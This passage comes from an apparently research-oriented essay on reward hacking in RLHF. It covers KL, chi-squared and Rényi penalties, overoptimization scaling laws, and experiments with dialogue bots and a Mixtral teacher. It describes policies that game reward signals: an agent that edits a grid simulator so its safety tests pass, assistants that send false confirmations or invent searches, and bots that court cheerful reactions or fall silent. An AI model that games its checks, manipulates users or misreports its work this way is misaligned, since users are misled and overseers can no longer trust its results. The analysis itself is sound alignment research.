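*Catastrophic Goodhart* also reports tests of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that hinted at a heavier tail.

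Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scored very highly. The best sequence was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Selecting the Llama model's better replies would gain far more reward for the same divergence. This is good evidence that a KL penalty blocks that exploit, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

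The tests measured the tail of the reward, and the researchers infer from this that the error is probably light-tailed too. Light tails would not explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the fall to dependence between error and quality, though it acknowledges that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones. If dependence is the explanation, light tails are less reassuring about user influence than they seem, because influence strategies are an example of that dependence.

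### Penalties that respond to large probability ratios

KL divergence misses the heavy-tailed exploits because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right] - 1$$

In the power-law example, the policy that favours rewards above 1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The policy that favours rewards above a million has a lower KL but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. If the reward has a finite variance, no policy can gain more than √χ² standard deviations, so a limit on chi-squared also limits the gain.

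Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this into a guarantee about the gold reward. They assume only that proxy and gold reward have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. For any policy that does nothing the reference policy never does, they prove that

$$\frac{\text{gold gain}}{\sigma_{gold}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

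where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain below 0.6 guarantees nothing. The theorem requires neither independence nor light tails.

It also suggests a penalty on the square root of chi-squared with weight σ_proxy × √(1−r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, points out that this weight keeps the policy closer to the reference when the correlation r is weaker. However, a developer needs gold rewards to measure r.

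The guarantee depends on where ratings correlate with quality. They probably do over all conversations, but they do not among failed bookings, and a positive overall r only ensures that users gain on average. Chi-squared divergence does respond more strongly than KL when training concentrates a harm on few people. In the earlier example, always manipulating the 2% of gameable users and manipulating everyone 4.8% of the time had the same average KL divergence, but the average chi-squared divergence is about 20 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

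Laidlaw and colleagues also propose measuring divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalties on action divergence, whether KL or chi-squared, did not improve on the reference policy in that environment, while penalties on occupancy divergence improved on it considerably. The two approaches are equivalent for single chatbot replies, but the researchers expect them to differ in multi-turn conversations. Small shifts in a user's beliefs at each turn could add up in the same way, but an occupancy penalty could detect them only if they showed in what the user wrote.

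In RLHF, the measured benefit of chi-squared over KL was small. A larger reward model served as the gold standard, and on it the reference policy scored 16.37, training without a penalty 9.16, training with a KL penalty 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty 16.94. These are medians of five runs at the best penalty weight for each method. The KL runs varied by 0.27, so the gap between the two penalties is within the noise. Choosing the best weight also requires the gold reward. Outside single-reply training, the chi-squared method needs an additional network, trained alongside the policy to distinguish its behaviour from the reference policy's.

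In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose using Rényi divergence instead of KL. Rényi divergence, which earlier gave a tighter cap on rare behaviours, has a parameter α that sets how heavily it counts large ratios. It equals KL at α = 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. They consider rewards whose probability of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), where θ below 1 means a heavy tail. For α above 1, they prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the proxy gain finite, though the bound grows faster when the tail is heavier. The bound doesn't cover power laws, whose tails are heavier than any of these.

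To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. Common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. Under a KL penalty, the score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties with α between 2 and 10, it generally rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern when they used a policy to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences. Some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty, because they used the same penalty weight throughout and, for any two policies, Rényi divergence with α above 1 is at least as large as KL divergence.

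Under Rényi regularization, the optimal policy multiplies each reply's probability by a power of (r − t), where r is the reply's reward and t is a threshold that depends on the budget, and gives zero probability to replies whose reward is below t. A Rényi limit can therefore eliminate an honest but unpopular reply, such as an error report, if users rate it low enough, whereas KL tilting only makes it rarer.

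### Harm without extreme rewards

Heavy tails are one cause of failure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes another, in which the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy maximizes a fixed proxy reward. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

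Because there are so many possible outcomes, a proxy built from limited information ranks most of them more or less arbitrarily, and an agent able to reach nearly any outcome will probably find a bad one that scores well. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain. The bound is the KL divergence between two yes/no distributions, one set by the safety threshold and the other by the result of optimizing an arbitrary reward, divided by the probability that even a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome.

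This bound varies enormously with its inputs. If optimizing an arbitrary reward yields 0.001 and the safety threshold is 0.5, the first factor is about 4 bits. With outcomes attainable one time in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, while a million thumbs-up clicks carry at most a million bits. With outcomes attainable one time in a trillion, it needs at least 500 gigabytes. But the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about any other or, in an extended version, about any outcome outside its own group. A pretrained language model generalizes much better than that, so these figures don't reliably indicate how many ratings an assistant needs.

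Marklund and colleagues' positive result is more relevant here. They show that however few bits the proxy may contain, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty together beat the best policy chosen without any information. They name early stopping and penalties toward a pretrained model as practical versions of this constraint. The theorem proves that a suitable strength exists but doesn't show how to find it, and its reference policy contains no information, unlike a pretrained model.

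### Clicks, ratings and engagement

A thumbs-up is worth 0 or 1 and a rating runs from 1 to 10, so neither can produce the unlimited rewards in the heavy-tailed theorem. By Pinsker's inequality, if a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, a policy within K nats of the reference can change its average by at most √(K/2). A budget of 0.02 nats therefore allows at most 10 percentage points more thumbs-up, or 0.9 points more on the ten-point scale. The same inequality limits the harm if the gold reward has a fixed range, but at 2 nats the limit equals the full range and no longer rules anything out.

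A bounded signal can still favour influence. If the reward is the click itself, one reply's reward can exceed another's by at most 1, so tilting multiplies the odds of a behaviour by at most exp(1/β_KL). With β_KL = 0.1, a false confirmation that appears in one in a thousand replies could rise to 96% of replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect by splitting the reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that raters reward. As the penalty weight shrinks, the spurious feature can come to dominate which replies the policy selects.

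Developers may also lose the bound when they turn user feedback into a reward. A reward model trained on clicks often outputs a score with no fixed maximum, and adding up ratings over a conversation gives a total that grows with the conversation's length.

Engagement signals are more worrying, though I infer this from the theorems, not from measured user data. Whether a user returns within a month is bounded, as a click is, but session length and spending have no natural ceiling. *Catastrophic Goodhart* cites financial returns as a familiar heavy-tailed reward. For the theorem to apply, the heavy tail must be in the outcomes of the reference policy's possible replies to a given user, with a few replies leading to enormously higher spending or longer sessions. A heavy tail across users isn't enough. If a few customers spend a thousand times the average whatever the assistant writes, the policy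 can't gain by reweighting its replies.

Session length could plausibly be heavy-tailed. Suppose a user leaves after each turn with a fixed probability that depends on the assistant's style. At 10% the session lasts 10 turns on average, and at 0.1% it lasts 1,000. If this probability is spread evenly between 0 and 20% across the reference policy's styles, one style in 200 would keep users for more than 1,000 turns on average, and the tail of expected session length would follow a power law. Real sessions have a maximum length because people need to sleep, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that a reward with a finite maximum can still behave like a heavy-tailed one if its values get large enough.

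Heavy tails across users could also do harm through noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that occasional extreme rewards can dominate the estimate used to compute each training step. One unusually long session in a batch could then reinforce whatever the assistant happened to do in it.

The simplest remedy is to cap the signal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* warns that capping backfires when the true goal is itself heavy-tailed. A trading agent with a capped reward, for example, would ignore very large gains and losses. Session length is only a proxy for how well the assistant served the user, so counting at most an hour per session would lose little that a developer should want. But a capped signal would still reward a strategy that reliably kept a lonely user talking for the whole hour.

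## Scaling laws for overoptimization of a fixed reward model

The theorems on reward error link the outcome of training to the shape of the error's distribution, which a developer rarely knows. Experiments can measure the outcome directly. Researchers optimize a policy increasingly far against a reward model, score its outputs by a better standard called the gold reward, and record the KL divergence at which that score stops rising. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so these experiments show how far a policy can safely move when it has nobody to influence.

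### KL distances in early RLHF runs

Stiennon and colleagues list the divergence that their summarization policies reached under different penalty weights:

| Reward model | Policy size (parameters) | β_KL | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Third version | 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Third version | 1.3 billion | 0.07 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
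| Third version | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 19.0 | 4.4 |
| Final version | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 18.0 | 4.2 |
| Final version | 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 14.0 | 3.7 |

Halving the KL weight β_KL from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence fivefold with the third reward model. In theory, if the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the exact optimum has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β_KL²), so halving the weight quadruples the divergence.

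These distances are large for such short texts. The summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so 14 nats is at least about 0.3 nats per token. By the formula given earlier, 14 nats would also be enough to make a one-in-a-million behaviour nearly certain, if the reward model had rewarded one. It evidently rewarded better summaries, because labellers preferred those of the larger final policy to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. With an earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues loosened the penalty further and produced a policy 250 nats from the reference. Under strong optimization, that reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

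In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons. They set β_KL to 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. Their reward model predicts that raters will prefer an answer scoring 0.1 points higher 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was completely unnecessary, and *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length, leaves it out. Claim (a), that penalties keep the optimization distance small, therefore fails for some published runs, which used little or no penalty.

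Bai and colleagues also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during most of training. They explain this with a series expansion. To leading order, changing the policy by a small amount ε changes the reward in proportion to ε, because the starting policy was not already optimal for the reward. The KL divergence grows in proportion to ε², because it starts at zero, its minimum. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL, and doubling it takes four times the divergence. This is why later work measures optimization distance by d = √KL.

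They concluded that most of their training changed the policy only slightly, and that in this range training resembles picking the best samples from the initial policy. They also conjectured that training in this range concentrates a model on behaviours it already has, while new skills come later. If so, keeping changes small gives little assurance against user influence, since the initial model may already produce false booking confirmations.

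To detect overoptimization without collecting more human judgements, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the second model scoring the policies lower. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization. The test can miss errors that both halves of the data share, such as flaws in the raters' judgement.

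### A larger model in place of the human raters

Human judgements are too expensive for plotting whole curves, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each pair, with no random errors. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back a tenth for testing.
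3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned to predict these choices.
4. The researchers optimized the policy against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results. Except in one set of runs, they used no KL penalty.

They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

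One example in the paper shows how selecting by proxy score affects individual answers. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters. Among 10 sampled answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and it was still the top answer at 1,000. At 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

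### The two laws and their peaks

For best-of-n sampling, the average gold reward followed

$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{bon} - \beta_{bon}\, d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{RL} - \beta_{RL} \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight β_KL. In both laws, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes it.

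For best-of-n, the distance follows directly from n, through the formula ln n − (n−1)/n:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Gao and colleagues chose the first law from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment at n = 60,000. The law predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the earlier data.

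Setting the derivative of each law to zero gives the distance at which the gold reward peaks. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so ln d = α/β − 1 and the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

with a gold reward of βd*.

The exponential makes the safe distance in reinforcement learning very sensitive to β. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats. A developer who misjudged β by a fifth would misjudge the safe KL divergence by a factor of nearly three.

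Dividing each law by its peak value removes the coefficients. At x times the peak distance, best-of-n achieves a fraction x(2 − x) of its maximum gain, and reinforcement learning achieves a fraction x(1 − ln x) of its own.

| Distance relative to the peak, x | KL relative to the peak, x² | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 44% | 60% |
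| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | −30% |

According to the second law, a reinforcement learning run that stops at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks keeps 85% of the attainable gain. This is the best argument in these experiments for short runs. The table also fits claim (b) fairly well, since for best-of-n the β term removes only 5% of the linear gain at a tenth of the distance to the peak. However, the developer needs gold rewards to find the peak.

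The second law is also least reliable at small distances. Its slope becomes infinite as d goes to zero, and Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold there. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which keeps the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. The law therefore describes the rise and fall of the gold reward better than the first fraction of a nat, where a strict penalty would hold the policy.

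### What the coefficients respond to

Larger proxy reward models did better under both methods. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and β fell as the proxies grew.

More comparison data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

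Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients using variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart, the steady loss to noise that the variance identity describes. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, which sets in more gradually with a larger proxy model. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

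"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy also moved less in KL for a given number of training steps. If this held generally, more capable assistants would not exploit a fixed reward model any sooner. But both policies are small by current standards, and skill at exploiting people may grow with capability even though skill at exploiting a reward model did not in this comparison.

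### KL as a measure of optimization

Within a single method, KL divergence consistently tracks how far a run has been optimized, and gold reward peaks at a consistent KL value. KL is not comparable between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and more before overoptimization began. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the policy from the previous step, and some of these changes may alter the text without affecting the proxy or the gold reward.

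When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to match best-of-n on gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak. A KL budget from best-of-n experiments therefore can't simply be carried over to reinforcement learning. Ten nats is strong selection in best-of-n but may be a modest amount of training in reinforcement learning.

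The evidence that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate set of runs. At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had the same gold reward as the unpenalized runs but a higher proxy reward. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two rewards, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have overestimated the improvement.

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm Gao and colleagues used, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift from the initial policy. This implicit restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, and they do not know why.

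### Replacing the reward model during training

A developer can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them and resume training the policy. Bai and colleagues did this with their chat assistants. In a controlled test, they trained two reward models on datasets of equal size, one containing only the original comparisons and the other mixing in comparisons of outputs from improved policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained against the second reward model.

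Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose the developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model and the same coefficients, and suppose that distances add up across rounds. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and k rounds together give

$$R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{RL} - \beta_{RL} \ln d + \beta_{RL} \ln k)$$

With k rounds, gold reward peaks at k times its former distance, and the peak is k times as high. With four rounds, the policy could reach 16 times the KL divergence before its gold reward fell. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the law fails at very short distances.

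If d adds up across rounds, a developer who measures KL only from the previous round's model can also miss most of the policy's movement. At one nat per round, ten rounds bring the policy to d = 10, which is 100 nats from the original reference.

An assistant that trains continually on its users' reactions is an extreme case of many rounds, because the ratings always concern its latest replies. This protects against an outdated reward model, but the ln k term only offsets the losses captured by β, and fresh ratings repeat any error the raters themselves make.

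### Training without a reward model

Some methods do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer inverts the tilting formula, so that β_KL × ln(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward, and trains the policy to give preferred answers a higher implicit reward than rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training also overoptimizes. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty weights each. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

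The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the KL weight allowed a large divergence, the win rate typically peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. So even a run of one pass or less, which is short by the usual measure, can overoptimize. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and overoptimized less than the other two methods.

Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law also fitted the win rates, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact formula. The 1-billion-parameter model had the largest increase in KL and overoptimized almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better. Policy size had only a weak effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but in DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy adds robustness,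 as a larger proxy reward model did in their experiments.

The researchers found a possible drawback of small KL budgets. An answer's length alone explained more of the implicit reward under small budgets, as well as in small models, where one might expect it. They hypothesize that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features. An agreeable tone could be such a feature in user ratings, so a tight budget might steer training toward flattery before accuracy. That extension is speculative, since the experiment measured only length.

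### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gold reward can rise by an amount on the order of √min(ln M, K).

Their model is a selection problem. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction ρ of the responses relevant. (They write p for this fraction, which measures how much the relevant responses to different prompts overlap. It is unrelated to the base rate p of a behaviour.) For any policy, they prove that

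$$\text{gold gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

The K in this bound comes from the budget, by the square-root rule for normal rewards given earlier, and the other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2ρM are relevant to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about any other response. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, so even a perfect choice among the compared responses gains at most about σ√(2 ln(2ρM)). A developer who compares every pair within a smaller set of responses can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

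The practical advice is to set the budget K near ln(ρM), because a smaller budget leaves gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. With M = 100,000 comparisons and an overlap ρ of 1%, K would be ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats. The theorem supports only part of this advice. It proves that optimizing beyond ln(ρM) brings no further gain, but in the model a proxy that uses the data optimally would level off, not decline. The evidence that it could decline comes from the experiments.

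This budget protects against errors from scarce data but does little to protect against influence. Making a behaviour with base rate p certain takes ln(1/p) nats, so a budget of ln(ρM) is just enough to do this for a behaviour with a base rate of 1/(ρM). In the example, training could turn a one-in-a-thousand false confirmation into the standard reply without exceeding the recommended budget. The rule also allows more KL as feedback accumulates, on the assumption that more comparisons bring the proxy closer to the goal. If many of the comparisons come from users whom the assistant has misled, the rule allows a larger budget even though the additional data do not correct the error.

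To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 sampled answers each. They optimized by best-of-n and by exponential tilting over the sampled answers, and recorded the highest gold reward for each amount of data. A curve in √(ln M) fitted to these peaks explained 97 to 99% of the variance with error-free labels, and 95 to 96% with about a third of the labels reversed. Curves in √M or M fitted much worse.

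A plain logarithm of M fit almost as well as its square root, and the data could not separate the two for the smallest proxy. Over this range ln M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.5 to 3.6, so the two curves are hard to tell apart. The evidence is strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth but weaker for the exact square root. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so the rule for choosing K rests mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels, and they list both as future work.

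### A judge that nobody can influence

In all the experiments with a gold model, that model has fixed weights, so no answer can change how it will score the next one. The policy in Rafailov and colleagues' study was likewise unable to change how GPT-4 judged its answers.

Gao and colleagues set adversarial Goodhart aside because their models were too weak for it. They think such effects could plausibly bring abrupt changes that would break the trends, so they warn against extrapolating. For training on user reactions, though, the weakness of their models matters less than the fact that their experiments had no rater who could be misled, since a policy can learn to influence users without intending to.

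Gao and colleagues name another omission as the main limitation of their work, the difference between the labels and what people actually want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their laws measure the gap between a reward model and the ratings it predicts, while user influence arises from the gap between the ratings and the user's interests. Larger reward models, more comparisons and fresh labels all narrow the first gap. If a reward model predicted ratings perfectly, the laws would show no overoptimization, but users would still give a false confirmation a thumbs-up.

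Bai and colleagues found an example of the second gap that involves no reaction from a user. They wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, while the other claimed to have done the search and gave a fluent explanation with subtle errors. Their reward models, trained on crowdworkers' preferences, scored the second much higher. The reward models may have been more prone to error because people, not a model, wrote the answers. But a policy that learned to invent searches would have scored higher with these reward models, and with any rater who did not check.

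The peak of a scaling law therefore does not show when a policy starts to influence users. A developer who stops training at the peak avoids the reward model's errors, but users' real benefit may have peaked earlier, depending on how soon training finds replies that influence them. Measuring that requires a conversation partner whose later messages depend on the policy's earlier ones.

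## A fixed KL budget tested in a conversation

Researchers have tried KL constraints on policies that exchange messages with people in some studies and with a language model in another.

### Chatbots rewarded for people's reactions

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 14,232 exchanges with human users. The site had vote buttons, but people seldom pressed them, so the main reward came from signals in the conversation itself:

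- positive emotion in the user's response, as scored by a model that predicts emojis in tweets, and a mood that improved over the conversation
- laughter, measured by counting "ha"
- the number of words the user typed and the length of the conversation
- similarity in meaning between the bot's reply and the user's message
- questions from the bot, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark

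These signals had nearly equal weights, and most of them reward a reply for its effect on the user.

The new bots learned only from the logged exchanges, without trying out replies on people. Their algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the future reward of each possible next word. It tends to overestimate the reward of words that rarely appear in the log, and then to choose those words. To counter this, the researchers penalized KL divergence from the pretrained dialogue model, with a weight equivalent to a β_KL of 2.

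Ninety crowdworkers then chatted with the bots and gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales. The bot trained without a penalty asked a question at every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The penalized bots wrote plausible English, but they became noticeably more cheerful and polite, and one told a user it was "so happy that you're not alone". Their five ratings (quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy) totaled 14.0 to 14.7 out of 35, compared with 11.9 for the unpenalized bot. The penalty prevented the crude exploit, but the penalized bots still drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did, without getting better quality ratings.

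The gap was wider in a follow-up, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained bots on 45,179 exchanges and recruited 80 crowdworkers, who talked with each bot for at least six turns. Positive reactions are in standardized units, with zero as the average.

| Model | Sum of the five ratings | Positive reactions from users |
|---|---|---|
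| Pretrained model | 16.0 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning, no KL penalty | 8.7 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| Soft Q-learning with KL penalty | 11.3 | 0.25 |

The penalized bots made people laugh more and express more positive emotion, but people rated them clearly lower than the original model. Jaques and colleagues think the bots had too little data and became repetitive because they settled into a narrow range of conversations that had gone well before. In a separate comparison of bots trained on one signal each, the bot rewarded for its own cheerful tone drew the most positive reactions and received the lowest ratings.

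In conversations with real people, a KL-penalized policy raised the proxy reward while the ratings fell. That is more than claim (b) allows at small distances, though neither paper reports the KL divergence of a whole conversation. The models were also small recurrent networks that people rated poorly even before reinforcement learning (2.65 out of 7 for quality), and relentless cheerfulness is a very mild form of influence.

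### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested a strict KL limit on a larger model. They used the base version of the open language model Mixtral, which was trained only to predict text. The policy writes a teacher's lines in a conversation. Unmodified Mixtral writes the student's lines and is also the reference policy. A small classifier scores how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1. The teacher's total reward is the sum of these scores over the episode, which ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

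The researchers first tried the usual penalty per token, but no weight they tried worked. At low weights, the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a high-reward strategy, and at high weights the policy never started to learn. So they built a fixed KL budget into the network. At each token, the network outputs the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the code mixes the trained distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that produces that divergence. The budget for the whole episode grew from zero to either 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training. These are tight limits for a whole conversation, since Stiennon and colleagues' final policies diverged by similar amounts on a single short summary.

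With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also replied with nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty exchanges add up to a high total reward because the episode has a fixed length. If an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8, an episode holds six ordinary exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 32 empty ones, worth 16. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

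Most of the KL divergence occurred in the first few replies. Once a transcript consists of blank lines, Mixtral predicts more blank lines, so the policy can stay silent with little further divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy could not guarantee empty replies or change the spacing, but it used almost all of the budget to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

Ten nats can make a behaviour certain only if its base rate is at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that simple, repetitive behaviour is more likely from Mixtral than from the people it imitates. The figure is rough, because the 10-nat policy was silent only part of the time. Still, it suggests that estimating base rates from human behaviour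 can make a KL budget look safer than it is.

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's transcripts better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat policy's transcripts to the 20-nat policy's 82% of the time. It also judged the base model's transcripts more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat policy's 96% of the time. The confidence intervals imply that each percentage comes from about 300 comparisons.

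The researchers then trained the policies further on chats of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average KL per token, empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A longer chat leaves more room for the new behaviour after a one-off switch.

These results count against claim (b) as a general rule, since a budget of 10 nats for a whole conversation was enough to make the policy clearly worse than its reference. But the policy exploited a classifier's scoring of blank text. It did not persuade the student or give it a false belief. Staying silent also probably took little KL partly because the student was a model that continues whatever pattern it sees. A human student would have typed "hello?" or left, and a teacher that stayed silent after that would have needed more KL. Some forms of influence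 may be easier to sustain with people. For example, once an assistant has agreed with a user's theory, the reference policy may tend to keep agreeing for consistency, but this experiment did not test that.

The experiment was also small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it makes sense if the aim is to see what a well-optimized policy does within its budget. But the run is informative about whether limited optimization protects users, since it had the same budget and did not fully find the exploit. The trained part of the policy was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, so a stronger learner might have found something else.

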